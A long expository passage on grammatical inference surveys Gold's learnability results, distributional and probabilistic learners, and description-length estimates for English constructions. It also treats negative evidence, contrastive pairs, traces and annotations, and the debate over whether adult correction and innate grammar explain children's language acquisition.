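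The learner cannot identify some simple languages, whichever automaton it is given. One is the copy language of strings with two identical halves, which the pattern learner identified from `aa` and `bb`. For any finite automaton, there are two different strings u and v of the same length that it treats alike. Both uu and vv are in the language, so the learner would treat the pair of halves (u, u) as replaceable by (v, v). But replacing the first two copies of u in uuuu, which is in the language, gives vvuu, which is not.

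The nested language fails for a similar reason. Any two of the pieces `)(`, `))((`, `)))(((` and so on share a context, one with enough opening brackets on the left and closing brackets on the right. But each piece needs a different minimum number of open brackets before it, so no two are interchangeable, and a finite automaton cannot distinguish them all.

Other distributional learners, which are algorithms that compare contexts, handle larger classes of languages by asking questions. *Learnability and Overgeneration in Computational Syntax* (Hao, 2019) sets out a hierarchy of these classes. Positive examples suffice for the lowest class, the substitutable languages, but the larger classes require a teacher who can say whether a given string is in the language. The learner in *Distributional Learning of Parallel Multiple Context-Free Grammars* (Clark and Yoshinaka, 2014) also needs such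 a teacher. It handles a type of grammar that, with some additions, can represent every syntactic phenomenon that linguists have claimed to find in human languages.

### Do natural languages meet the conditions?

Clark and Eyraud tested their learner on a well-known problem about English questions. To turn "the man who is hungry is ordering dinner" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front, not the first. Noam Chomsky had argued that children almost never hear questions of this kind yet form them correctly, which suggested innate knowledge of grammar. The learner received six short sentences, none of which was a question of this kind. It generated "is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" and did not generate the version that moves the first "is". It had found "the man" and "the man who is hungry" in the same context, and had also found "hungry" and "ordering dinner"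 in the same context, so it could substitute one for the other in each pair and combine the two substitutions.

This shows that a learner can get a construction right without having seen an example of it. It is not evidence that English is substitutable, and Clark and Eyraud concede that on more realistic samples the learner would eventually generate the incorrect questions too. Berwick and colleagues (2011), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, give a simple proof that English is not substitutable. "Eagles eat" and "eagles eat apples" are both sentences, so "eat" and "eat apples" share a context. But replacing "eat" with "eat apples" in the second sentence produces the ungrammatical "eagles eat apples apples". They derive a similar error for West Flemish, and remark that virtually no two phrases are interchangeable in every context.

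A finer condition would block the swap if the learner could distinguish a verb from a verb with its object, but that distinction would have to come from something other than the examples. Some evidence suggests that one of the weaker conditions is common among grammars in general. Clark's *Testing Distributional Properties of Context-Free Grammars* found that nearly all of a sample of randomly generated grammars had the "finite kernel property", which means that for each placeholder a finite set of strings is enough to determine the contexts in which it can occur. However, human languages are not random grammars, and the learners that use this property are among those that need a teacher.

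The conditions also admit languages that look nothing like human ones. Substitutability excludes English, but Hao points out that it allows MIX, whose completely free word order linguists regard as unnatural, and the language of all strings whose length is a multiple of some fixed number.

### A guarantee that positive data cannot check

Four of the learners described so far infer four different languages from the bracket strings `()`, `()()` and `(())`. The table compares their guesses on three strings none of them has seen.

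| Learner | Guess | `((()))` | `())(` | `())` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses between the two bracket rules, nested first | properly nested | yes | no | no |
| Collects neighbouring pairs | begins with `(` and ends with `)` | yes | no | yes |
| Merges beginnings (reversible) | nested to depth 2 at most | no | no | no |
| Swaps pieces (substitutable) | equally many of each bracket | yes | yes | no |

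Every learner's guesses fit the data, but each learner is proven to succeed only when the target language belongs to a particular class. Positive examples cannot confirm that it does. They cannot rule it out either, at least for the strictly local, reversible and substitutable languages, because all three classes include the language of all strings, which is consistent with any set of positive examples.

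A learner that has settled on a guess may still be wrong. The pair-collecting learner stops changing its guess after `ab` and `aabb` whether the source is a+b+, where the guess is right, or a^n b^n, where it is wrong. Even a complete grammar for the target might not be enough to check the assumption that the target belongs to the class, since Clark and Eyraud note that no algorithm can decide in general whether a context-free grammar defines a substitutable language. Kuriyama therefore treats membership of the class as a promise about the target, which the learner relies on but does not test.

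An observer therefore cannot infer that a learner has learned the nested rule just because it was trained on nested strings and its guess has stopped changing. The observer also needs to know which languages the learner treats as possible, and needs some reason from outside the positive examples to think that the target is one of them. A single reliable report that `())(` is not in the language would be such outside information, and would show that the piece-swapping learner is wrong.

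## Can the frequencies of examples replace negative examples?

Nested strings never contradict the equal-count rule, but if that rule were correct, strings like `())(` would probably have appeared by now. The absence of strings that a broad guess makes likely counts against that guess. Linguists call this indirect negative evidence.

*'Ideal learning' of natural language* (Chater and Vitányi, 2007) gives the example of a child who has heard "went" many times and "goed" never. If "goed" were acceptable, the child would almost certainly have heard it. This inference does not help the learner meet Gold's definition, which also requires success on a text where "goed" is correct but first appears after a billion examples of "went". Using a word's absence as indirect negative evidence therefore requires some assumption about how the examples are produced.

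### Weighing the two bracket rules

Five of the 20 equal-count strings of length 6 are nested. Suppose the source picks strings of this length uniformly at random from its language. A given nested string then has probability 1/5 if the language is the nested one and 1/20 if it is the equal-count one, so each nested string favours the nested rule by 4 to 1. If the picks are independent, the ratios multiply, so ten nested strings favour the nested rule by 4^10, or about a million to one. Longer strings give stronger evidence, because a nested string with n pairs of brackets gives a ratio of n + 1. Five nested strings of length 40 therefore favour the nested rule by about four million to one.

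These ratios compare how well the two rules predict the data. To compare the rules' probabilities, the learner must multiply each ratio by the prior odds, the odds it gave the rules before seeing any data. A learner that initially thought the nested rule a million times less probable than the other rule would consider the two about equally probable after ten strings.

The same calculation works in bits. An efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a string of probability p. This is about 4.3 bits per string under the equal-count rule and 2.3 under the nested rule, a saving of 2 bits per string. If the nested rule takes 20 more bits to state because it has an extra condition, the saving on ten strings offsets them.

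### Horning's probabilistic grammars

Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, turned this reasoning into a learning procedure. A probabilistic context-free grammar assigns a probability to each replacement rule, and therefore to every string. Horning assumes that the learner has a list of such grammars, each with a known prior probability, and that no grammar derives the same string in more than one way. He also assumes that one of these grammars generates the examples independently of one another, and calls this "the really strong condition".

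The learner guesses the grammar with the highest product of prior probability and likelihood. The likelihood is the probability that the grammar gives to the examples. The learner has to check only finitely many grammars on the infinite list. It finds the first grammar that generates all the examples and computes its product. Since no likelihood exceeds 1, any grammar whose prior is smaller than this product must have a lower product, and only finitely many grammars have a prior at least that large.

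In one of Horning's examples, the data are ten strings with 32 letters in total, such as `baba` and `abba`, each containing an even number of a's. One candidate grammar generates every non-empty string of a's and b's, and a second generates only those with an even number of a's. Horning derives the priors from the probability of producing each grammar's rules at random, so the first grammar takes 15 bits to encode and the second takes 23. The first has four equally likely options at each letter, so the strings take 2 bits per letter, while the second has three, so they take about 1.58. Adding the bits for the grammar and the strings gives 79 for the first and about 74 for the second. The narrower grammar started out 256 times less probable than the broader one, but after ten strings it is roughly 40 times more probable.

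Horning proves that the probability of guessing any grammar other than the best one tends to zero as the sample grows. The best grammar is the one with the highest prior among those that give every string the same probability as the true source. The candidates can include grammars for every finite language and for infinite languages, a class of languages that no learner can identify from text.

Gold's theorem already covers learners that count frequencies, so Heinz rejects many researchers' conclusion that statistical learners are more powerful than the learners Gold considered. Research on statistical learners has instead changed the set of texts on which the learner must succeed. Gold showed that restricting the texts can make learning possible even without probabilities. If a suitably limited type of computer program must produce the text, a learner can go through a list of such programs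 and guess the first that fits the text so far.

In a 1988 technical report, *Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples*, Angluin extended the positive result well beyond context-free grammars. Heinz explains that the result holds whenever a program can list the possible distributions and compute their probabilities to any desired accuracy.

### A learner that prefers short descriptions

Chater and Vitányi drop the requirement that sentences be independent. They assume only that some computer program, supplied with random coin flips, produces the whole stream of language. Their learner considers every such program and gives more weight to shorter ones.

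To define the weights, suppose a general-purpose computer is fed random bits as its program. Each program of l bits has probability 2^(−l). Let λ(x) be the probability that the computer's output begins with the sequence x. After seeing x, the learner assigns probability λ(x0)/λ(x) to the next symbol being 0.

Let μ be the true distribution and K the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. The random bits begin with that program with probability 2^(−K), and the output then follows μ. So λ(x) is at least 2^(−K) times μ(x), whatever x is. A code based on λ therefore wastes at most K bits compared with a code based on μ, even on an endless corpus. Every inaccurate prediction wastes some of those bits, which leads to a bound that Ray Solomonoff published in 1978:

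Σ (expected squared error of the n-th prediction) ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K ≈ 0.35K

If K is 10,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 3,500. Each prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to this total, so the learner can expect to make at most about 350,000 such predictions, however long it listens.

Chater and Vitányi use the same argument to bound overgeneralisation. At each position in the corpus, the learner gives some probability to words that the grammar forbids there. They prove that the expected sum of these probabilities over an infinite corpus is at most K/ln 2, or about 1.44K. (Their derivation supports a tighter bound of K ln 2, about 0.69K.) If K is 10,000, the expected average over the first million words is at most about 1.4%, and this average tends to zero as the corpus grows. They also bound the opposite error, proving that the expected number of words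 whose probability the learner underestimates by a factor of 100 or more is at most about K/5.2.

Chater and Vitányi conclude that a learner can acquire highly accurate grammaticality judgements from positive examples. In their bounds, accuracy is weighted by how often each situation arises, so a mistake about a sentence that nobody would ever say hardly counts. They defend this as a reasonable standard, since native speakers themselves probably disagree about infinitely many sentences. They also assume that the corpus contains no errors.

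Moreover, λ gives every finite sequence a probability above zero, because some program prints it. The theorem shows that forbidden continuations receive less and less probability on average, but it gives no threshold below which the learner should call a sentence ungrammatical.

### How much English would it take?

These bounds do not show how long it takes to learn a particular rule. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011), in *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, report estimates that Hsu and Chater made a year earlier for 15 English constructions. One construction is the contraction of "going to" to "gonna", which is possible before a verb ("I'm gonna leave") but not before a place ("I'm gonna the store").

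The method compares two grammars that are identical except that one includes the restriction. Stating the restriction takes extra bits, but it saves bits whenever "going to" comes before a place. Speakers never contract it there, yet without the restriction the code must still specify at each use whether they did. As a made-up example, if the restriction takes 100 bits to state and saves half a bit per occurrence, the savings equal the extra bits after 200 occurrences. A child who hears 50 a year would need four years to hear that many.

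Hsu and colleagues took their frequencies from a corpus of 385 million words of American English, 90% of it written, and assumed that a child hears about 6 million words a year. *Language Learning From Positive Evidence, Reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) describes the resulting learning times as ranging from months to more than a lifetime. The longest was 3,800 years, for the restriction on "wanna" that allows "Who do you wanna beat?" but not "Who do you wanna win?"

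How quickly a learner picks up a restriction depends on more than the verb's frequency. "Gave the hospital some money" is a more common pattern than "gave some money to the hospital", so the absence of "donated the hospital some money" is more conspicuous, which makes the restriction on "donate" easier to learn. The method also predicts that a learner will overgeneralise at first, while the savings are still too small to justify the restriction, and then retreat, as children often do.

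The absolute figures depend on the coding scheme. Reducing the assumed number of symbols in the child's grammar from 100,000 to 200 roughly halves every learning time, so Hsu and colleagues treat the estimates as a ranking. But half of the 3,800 years estimated for the restriction on "wanna" is still far too long. If speakers know the restriction, they must be using something the calculation leaves out, such as a more general rule or an innate bias.

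To test the ranking, Hsu and colleagues asked 200 native speakers to rate acceptable and unacceptable versions of each construction. The two ratings differed more for constructions with shorter predicted learning times, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63 in two sets of sentences. The correlations with raw frequency were 0.43 and 0.38, and neither was statistically significant. These results fit the idea that people learn these restrictions from their input, but 15 constructions are too few to show that description length is a better predictor than frequency.

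### Can any real learner do this?

No program can compute λ exactly. Chater and Vitányi reply that their aim is to find out how much information positive examples contain, and that a real learner could use a short description without finding the shortest. They leave open how much worse such a learner would do than the ideal one. It might do almost as well, or it might extract very little of the information.

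Horning's learner is computable but slow. Between several hundred and a few thousand grammars are at least as simple as his grammar for an even number of a's, and only about 20 of them generate all ten examples. For grammars two or three times as complex, he estimates that there are a million or a billion alternatives. Heinz notes that the learners known to succeed on the very large classes all search through such lists, and that none of these learners is feasible.

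No algorithm can identify every computable distribution exactly from independent samples, although Hsu and colleagues had announced one that would. *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (2014) proves that this is impossible even for biased coins, if the probability of heads may be any computable number. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) restates their claim for sets of distributions that a program can list, which excludes the set of all computable distributions. So an exact learner needs a suitable class of candidates in advance, as in Gold's setting.

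### Does the prior decide the answer?

Different priors can lead to different guesses from the same data. Horning replies that any prior that gives the correct grammar a probability above zero leads to the same result in the end, and that a bad prior only delays it. For λ, the prior depends on the programming language the learner uses to measure length. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data.

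That number matters when data are limited. Chater and Vitányi estimate that familiar grammar formalisms differ by hundreds or perhaps thousands of bits. If the nested rule started with a disadvantage of 1,000 bits, and each nested string of length 6 offset 2 bits, a learner would need 500 such strings to overcome it.

Heinz objects that a learner open to every computable pattern explains too little about human languages. He imagines a language in which an even number of adjectives follow the noun and an odd number precede it. The ideal learner would eventually acquire this rule, but he expects that children never would, however many examples they heard. Defenders of the ideal learner could answer that children hear too few examples during childhood to justify the more complicated rule. Deciding between the two explanations would require calculating how much data the ideal learner needs for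 such a rule, as Hsu and colleagues did for English contractions.

### When a broad grammar imitates a narrow one

The 4-to-1 ratio for the bracket strings assumed uniform sampling. Suppose instead that a source for the equal-count language spreads probability 0.999 evenly over the five nested strings of length 6, and 0.001 over the other 15. It can still produce all 20, but each nested string now has probability 0.1998, against 0.2 under the nested rule, so the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.001. Ten nested strings then favour the nested rule by only 1.01 to 1, and odds of a million to one require about 13,800 strings. If the other 15 strings have a total probability of one in a billion, the same odds require nearly 14 billion.

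A probabilistic equal-count grammar can do this for strings of every length if it uses its extra rule, which lets X become `)X(X`, rarely enough. However many examples a learner requires before it rejects the equal-count rule, some equal-count source will probably produce only nested strings for that many examples.

With two candidate languages, the learner can recover because a non-nested string eventually appears. With Gold's class, which contains the infinite language A of all strings of a's and its finite parts L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, the learner can keep guessing wrongly forever. This can happen when the target is A and the probabilities of `a`, `aa`, `aaa` and so on fall extremely steeply, at a rate chosen for the particular learner. Each longer string then arrives so late that the learner has already guessed the finite language of the strings seen so far, so random sampling has the same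 effect as Gold's adversary.

Angluin's 1988 report contains the general result, which Heinz also describes. If the examples may follow any distribution, and the learner must succeed with probability above 2/3, the identifiable classes are exactly those identifiable from ordinary text. Her positive result avoids this limit because the learner knows a list of the possible distributions, and the list does not include a distribution designed to make that learner fail.

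*Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) makes a weaker assumption. The learner need not know the distribution, but it can compute a minimum probability for each string in each language. Suppose every source for the equal-count language must produce `)(` at least 1% of the time. The chance that 1,000 examples from such a source include no `)(` is at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a learner that sees none in 1,000 examples can safely prefer the nested rule.

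Whether human speech satisfies any such assumption is an empirical question. Heinz doubts that one fixed distribution generates everything a person hears, since what people say depends on many things besides grammar. He knows of no research that has tested the idea.

### Low loss can hide wrong strings

Next-symbol training also relies on frequencies. It reduces the loss, which is the average number of bits needed to encode the training data using the model's probabilities. The losses on a string's symbols add up to log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the model gives the string.

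Suppose a model samples from P, the true distribution over nested strings, with probability 0.999, and from R, any other distribution over strings, with probability 0.001. The model gives every string at least 0.999 times its true probability, so the expected loss rises by at most log₂(1/0.999), which is less than 0.0015 bits per string. If R gives some probability to every non-nested string, the model can generate all of them.

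A lemma in Chater and Vitányi's proof shows that this is also the minimum extra loss. A model that gives a share Δ of its probability to strings that never occur must have an extra loss of at least log₂(1/(1 − Δ)) bits per string. This is hard to detect. If the losses on individual strings have a standard deviation of 2 bits, the average over a million test strings has a standard error of 0.002 bits, which is larger than the whole effect. Usually nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, so there is no exact value to compare the average with.

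Leaving out correct strings raises the loss much more. Suppose a correct string makes up 1% of the data, and a model gives it a thousandth of its true probability and scales up the others to compensate. The loss rises by about 0.085 bits per string, nearly 60 times as much as in the first case. Minimising loss therefore puts strong pressure on a model to include common correct strings but very little pressure to exclude wrong ones, unless training also favours simpler models.

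Truncated support, which drops next symbols whose probability is below a cut-off, removes some of the wrong strings but not necessarily all. Suppose P opens a bracket with probability 1/2 at every step and otherwise closes one, or ends the string if none is open. R ignores nesting and at every step opens a bracket with probability 0.7, closes one with probability 0.2 and ends the string with probability 0.1. In the mixture, a closing bracket at the very start has probability 0.0002, so a cut-off of 0.02 excludes `)(`.

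After 20 opening brackets, however, R matters much more. P produces that beginning about once in a million strings, and R about 800 times in a million. R therefore accounts for nearly half of the mixture's strings that begin this way, even though its weight is only 0.001. As a result, the mixture ends the string there with a probability of about 0.046. This probability and those of the 20 opening brackets are all above the cut-off, so the truncated support contains a string of 20 brackets that never close.

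## What do negative examples add, and do learners need them?

If a learner wrongly guesses the "equal-count" rule, which requires only as many `(` as `)`, no nested string will contradict the guess, but one reliable report that `)(` is not in the language will refute it. Linguists call such a report direct negative evidence, as opposed to the indirect negative evidence that a learner gets from frequencies.

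### Identification from an informant

With an informant, which labels every string "in" or "out", a simple strategy succeeds. The learner lists the candidate languages as C₁, C₂, C₃, … and always guesses the first one that agrees with every label so far. Let Cⱼ be the first candidate that equals the target. Each earlier candidate differs from the target on at least one string, and the informant eventually presents that string with its correct label, which rules the candidate out. Once all the earlier candidates are ruled out, the learner guesses Cⱼ, and no later label contradicts it.

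On a text, the same strategy can get stuck on a guess that is too large. If the list begins with A, the language of all strings of a's, and the target is its finite subset L₃, no text for L₃ ever contradicts A. An informant eventually labels `aaaa` "out", so the learner rejects A.

Gold proved that an informant makes every countable class of languages identifiable, so tell-tale sets no longer matter. A class is countable if we can put its languages in a list, as we can with the regular, context-free and context-sensitive languages.

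The learner here may be any function. Johnson sets out a limit for computable learners in an appendix on Gold's results. They can identify the primitive recursive languages, which a program can decide using only loops whose length is fixed before they start, but not the class of all languages that some program can decide. No program can list decision procedures for all of these languages without also listing programs that sometimes run forever, and a learner that tests such a program may never get an answer. Gold's proof rules out every other computable strategy too.

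An informant can withhold the decisive label for as long as it likes, so there is still no fixed number of examples by which the learner must have identified the target. Random sampling makes a long delay unlikely. Suppose the labelled strings are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every string some probability, and that each of 100 earlier candidates disagrees with the target on strings of total probability at least 0.01. A given candidate then has at most a 0.99^1000 chance of fitting all of the first 1,000 examples, so the chance that any of the 100 does is at most about 0.4%. This bound shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) treats exponential rates for identification from positive and negative examples in general.

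### Which negative examples help

A string labelled "out" refutes every candidate that contains it and no others. Labelling `)(` "out" refutes the equal-count rule, which allows that string, but labelling `(((` "out" refutes neither bracket rule, because both already exclude it.

Of the 16 bracket strings of length 4, 14 are not nested, and only four of those satisfy the equal-count rule. So if the target is the nested language, 29% of the possible negative examples of this length distinguish the rules. The share is 12% at length 40 and zero at any odd length. A learner that sees 20 random non-nested strings of length 40 has about an 8% chance of seeing none that distinguish the rules.

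Negative examples are rarely a random sample. In the transformer experiment with the two bracket rules, every negative example had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and adding more examples of that kind would not have helped distinguish the rules.

Whether a negative example helps also depends on the other candidates. If the candidates are the full nested language and its restrictions to a maximum depth of 1, 2, 3 and so on, the label on `)(` is useless, because no candidate contains that string. When the target allows a depth of at most 3, the learner needs a properly nested string of depth 4 or more labelled "out" to rule out the full language. But in Gold's class of A and its finite parts, any non-empty string labelled "out" refutes A. A learner can guess A until it sees one, and then guess the smallest finite language that fits the examples.

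### Pairs known only to differ

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a weaker signal in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*. The learner sees pairs of strings and knows that exactly one string in each pair is in the language, but not which one. Every string in the language must appear in some pair, but strings outside it need not.

The pair `()` and `)(` refutes the equal-count rule, because that rule puts both strings in the language and exactly one should be. The pair `()` and `(((` fits both rules. If the target is the equal-count language, `)(` must eventually appear, paired with a string that has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Neither string is nested, so that pair refutes the nested rule. A learner can therefore identify whichever language is the target by guessing the nested rule until a pair contradicts it, then switching to the equal-count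 rule.

Other classes become harder to learn. A language and its complement, the set of all strings outside it, have the same valid pairs, so no learner can identify a class that contains both. The same problem can arise with languages that are not complements. Suppose one candidate contains the strings of a's and the other the strings of b's. A single positive example would distinguish them, but the endless sequence of pairs (`a`, `b`), (`aa`, `bb`), (`aaa`, `bbb`) and so on fits both.

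Li and colleagues give the exact condition for classes that exclude the empty language and the language of all strings, neither of which has any valid pairs. The class must be identifiable from text, and any two candidates must share at least one string and together contain every string, unless one contains the other.

To see why, consider two candidate languages, neither containing the other, and suppose that some string belongs to neither. An adversary can pair each string in both languages with one in neither, and each string in only the first with one in only the second. Each candidate then contains exactly one string from every pair, so the learner cannot choose between them. If every string belongs to at least one candidate, a string in both cannot be paired this way. When it appears, its partner must be outside the target and therefore in the other candidate. That candidate contains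 both strings, so the pair rules it out.

So a learner can identify fewer of these classes from pairs than from positive examples, even though every pair contains a negative example. The learner loses more by not knowing which string is correct than it gains from seeing an incorrect one.

This can reverse when the data contain errors. One example is the class of languages that each lack exactly one string. If a text may include a single wrong example, a list of all possible strings is an acceptable text for every language in the class, so no learner can succeed. With pairs, every correct pair must include the missing string, because it is the only one outside the language. The learner can count how many pairs leave out each string it has seen, and guess that the string with the lowest count is the missing one.

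Suppose the strings are whole numbers, the missing number is 3, and the pairs are (3, 0), (3, 1), (0, 4), (3, 2), (3, 4) and (3, 5). The third pair is wrong because it leaves out 3. It is the only pair that does, while every other number is left out of at least four pairs. As more pairs arrive, only errors can add to the count of pairs that leave out 3, but the count for every other number grows without limit. The method therefore works despite any finite number of wrong pairs, and the learner does not need to know how many to expect.

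The two bracket languages are less robust. If at most k pairs are wrong and the learner knows k, it can switch to "equal-count" after seeing k + 1 pairs that violate the nested rule. If it knows only that the number of errors is finite, no strategy works, because each new violation may be another error. If errors may continue forever, however rarely, Li and colleagues prove that an adversary can make any two languages indistinguishable.

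### Traces and annotations

Explaining the correct strings can also help the learner. Peng, Saberi and Velegkas (2026), in *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace*, give the learner each positive example with a trace, a record of the steps by which some fixed machine accepts the string. They study traces because language models improve when they train on written-out reasoning. They prove that, with perfect traces, a single learner can identify every language that a Turing machine can recognise, without negative examples.

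For a finite automaton, the trace is the sequence of states it passes through. The learner can rebuild the automaton by recording each transition it observes and treating every other transition as leading to rejection. The rebuilt automaton never accepts a wrong string, because it uses only real transitions. The reconstruction is eventually complete, because an automaton has finitely many transitions and every one that a correct string uses appears in some trace the learner sees. A Turing machine likewise has a finite table of instructions, and its trace includes the contents of its tape at every step.

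Gold's adversary relied on `aa` looking the same whether the target is L₃ or A, but the traces for `aa` differ. A small automaton for A stays in one accepting state after the first `a`, so its trace shows that state twice. An automaton for L₃ cannot repeat a state on the way to accepting a string, because repeating that loop would let it accept infinitely many strings, and L₃ is finite.

A full trace gives the learner a lot of information, which needs to be accurate. Peng and colleagues also consider partial and corrupted traces, and find that how much error a learner can tolerate depends on the level of the Chomsky hierarchy.

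Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, show that much shorter notes are enough and that they need not come from a machine. An annotator attaches one "colour" to each beginning of a string, from the empty beginning to the whole string. For an alphabet of k symbols, k + 1 colours suffice for any countable class. If a beginning can still grow into a string of the language, its colour is the sum of two numbers:

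- 1 if the beginning is already a complete string of the language, and 0 otherwise;
- the number of symbols that could come next in some string of the language.

With two brackets there are three colours. In the nested language, every beginning of a correct string has colour 2. While a bracket is open, the string is incomplete and either bracket may follow. When no bracket is open, the string is complete, but only an opening bracket may follow. In the equal-count language, either bracket may always follow, so complete strings have colour 3. The string `()` therefore has the colours 2, 2, 2 under the nested rule and 3, 2, 3 under the equal-count rule. A learner that had wrongly guessed "equal-count" would discover the mistake from the first annotated string.

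The general proof compares a target with a larger candidate that contains it. Take any string z in the larger language but not in the target. If z can be extended to a string of the target, then z has a lower colour under the target, because it is complete only in the larger language. If it cannot, z reaches a point where its next symbol is possible in the larger language but not in the target, and the colour under the target is lower there. In both cases, some string of the target passes through the point where the colours differ. That string eventually appears and refutes the larger candidate, so the learner can again guess the first candidate that fits everything so far.

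These annotations work because they carry information about strings the learner never sees. A colour of 2 before the first symbol of `()` implies that no correct string begins with a closing bracket. A more obvious scheme, marking each beginning as in or out of the language, does not help the learner distinguish the two bracket rules. It would label `(` and `((` as "out", but both rules exclude those strings anyway. The string `)(` would distinguish the rules, but it never gets a label because no nested string begins with it.

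In *Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification* (2026), the same three researchers reduce the annotation to one bit per whole string, which is enough for any countable class of infinite languages. They take each pair of candidates in which one contains the other, choose a new string from the smaller language, and colour it red if the smaller language is the target or blue if the larger one is. With the two bracket languages, they could colour `()` red for "nested" and blue for "equal-count". If the class also includes finite languages, a third colour can mark those.

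Such a bit is part of a code that the annotator and the learner have agreed on in advance, not an explanation of its string, and the annotator has to know the target language to assign it. In the simplest version, the code for a language also depends on the other candidates. Charikar and colleagues prove that one two-colour scheme can serve every countable class of infinite languages at once, but that no such scheme with finitely many colours can be explicit, in the standard sense that the colouring is a Borel map. The result shows how little information identification requires in principle. Comments in computer code or a model's written reasoning would help in this way only if they differed systematically between the true language and its larger rivals.

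### Do adults correct children's grammar?

Children overgeneralise, saying "goed" for example, and they leave out articles that adult English requires. If adults reliably corrected such errors, a child would have something like an informant, at least for the sentences the child produces. Much of the debate about innate grammar has therefore been about whether adults do this.

The classic study, Brown and Hanlon's *Derivational complexity and order of acquisition in child speech* (1970), used recorded conversations between three young children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, and their mothers. It compared how often the mothers explicitly approved or disapproved of well-formed and ill-formed utterances, and found no difference. The mothers responded to whether a statement was true. Eve's mother approved when Eve said of her "He a girl", but Sarah's mother disapproved of a grammatical remark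 about an "animal farmhouse" because the building was a lighthouse.

Even explicit correction may fail. In an exchange that David McNeill published in 1966, a child says "Nobody don't like me", repeats it through a long series of corrections, and finally says "Nobody don't likes me". MacWhinney reports in *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition* (2004) that children tend to ignore corrective feedback.

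But three families are a small sample, and parents can react in ways other than explicit approval. Later studies looked for subtler differences, such as whether parents rephrase ungrammatical sentences more often than grammatical ones. Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, called such patterns "noisy feedback" and calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word more than 85 times to conclude with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical. He also argued that no type of noisy feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error.

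A made-up example shows why the number is so large. Suppose a parent rephrases 20% of a child's ungrammatical sentences and 12% of the grammatical ones. A rephrasing favours "ungrammatical" by only 5 to 3, and the lack of one favours "grammatical" by 11 to 10. A child who started with even odds would need, on average, about 180 responses to the same ungrammatical sentence to reach odds of 99 to 1 that it was wrong.

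The calculation assumes that the child tests one sentence at a time, but a child testing a rule can combine the responses to every sentence that uses that rule. A child won't say "I goed to the park" 180 times, but might well use "goed" that often in different sentences. To combine the responses, the child must work out which part of each sentence the parent was reacting to, which can't be determined from the rate of rephrasing alone.

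Children might learn that a sentence was wrong from what an adult says in reply. Chouinard and Clark, in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence* (2003), analysed recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults often checked what a child meant by restating it in the conventional form. They reformulated sentences with errors significantly more often than they repeated sentences without them, and they reformulated errors of pronunciation, word form, word choice and syntax at similar rates. The children often responded by repeating the corrected element or acknowledging it.

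Chouinard and Clark argue that an adult's reformulation of a child's sentence shows the child both that there is an error and where it is, because the two versions have the same meaning but differ in form. Together, the two versions resemble one of Li and colleagues' pairs, except that the child can tell which version is the adult's. A reformulation is still an unreliable sign of an error, since adults also rephrase correct sentences.

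Marcus also objected that the difference in parents' replies may follow from how researchers define the categories of reply. Nearly everything parents say is grammatical, so they would rarely repeat an ungrammatical sentence word for word, even if they paid no attention to grammar. This is a good reason not to credit parents with teaching, but a child could use the difference whatever its cause.

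The two sides are partly answering different questions. Chouinard and Clark's evidence supports the claim that some children receive corrective information and notice it. But repeating a corrected word in the next turn does not show a lasting change in grammar, and evidence from five children cannot show that all children receive such help. Marcus mainly asked whether correction is necessary. If even a few children learn to speak normally without it, then it is not necessary, and something else must explain how they stop making errors.

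### From Gold's theorem to innate grammar

Ramscar and Yarlett (2007), who reject the conclusion, set out the usual argument. What children hear is an inconsistent and incomplete guide to the language, so they inevitably form wrong hypotheses. They apparently cannot recover without correction, and they do not get the kind they need. Many writers have taken Gold's theorem to be the mathematical proof behind this reasoning. Johnson reconstructs their argument as follows:

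1. If nothing constrains language acquisition, then either children have negative data or natural languages are unlearnable.
2. Any such constraints must be innate.
3. Children do not have negative data.
4. Natural languages are learnable.
5. Therefore there are innate constraints on language acquisition.

Critics have mostly attacked the third step. Johnson's main objection is that "learnable" has two meanings. For Gold, a class of languages is learnable if it is identifiable in the limit. In the sense that matters for children, a class is learnable, or "acquirable", if almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment, comes to speak the language or something very close to it between the ages of about one and five.

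Identifiability and acquirability do not imply each other. A class of languages is identifiable if some function, of any kind, can learn it from every text, however strange, with no time limit. Acquirability requires real children to succeed, but only in normal environments and within a few years, after about 4.3 million sentences by one estimate that Johnson cites.

If "learnable" means "identifiable", Gold's theorem supports the first step, but the fourth is unfounded, because the fact that children learn English from ordinary conversation is no evidence that they would learn it from every possible text. If it means "acquirable", the fourth step is plainly true, but the theorem doesn't support the first.

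Learning from positive examples alone does restrict learners in Gold's sense, because every language in an identifiable class needs a tell-tale set. This limits which languages a learner can identify, but not necessarily which it can guess. A learner might be able to guess any regular language and still identify only some of them.

Johnson concludes that not even this much follows for children. The theorem depends on the choice of candidates, the range of texts and the standard of success. Relaxing any one of these may be enough to avoid its result, and assumptions about how often sentences occur can do this.

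Even if the theorem did require a restriction on children's hypotheses, the restriction would not have to be innate, because the theorem does not address where the learner's way of guessing came from. The restriction would not have to be specific to language either. Suppose a learner can keep track of at most seven open brackets because its memory is limited, and so considers only the languages nested to a depth of at most 1, 2 and so on up to 7. Any finite class of languages is identifiable from text, so the memory limit removes the difficulty. The limit may well be innate, but it would affect the learner's arithmetic and planning as much as its grammar.

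Chater (2004) points out in *What can be learned from positive data?* that scientists also learn from positive data, since they observe what happens and never receive a list of observations that could not have occurred. If learning from positive data alone required innate knowledge of the subject, he remarks, people would need a "Cosmology Acquisition Device" to make progress in cosmology.

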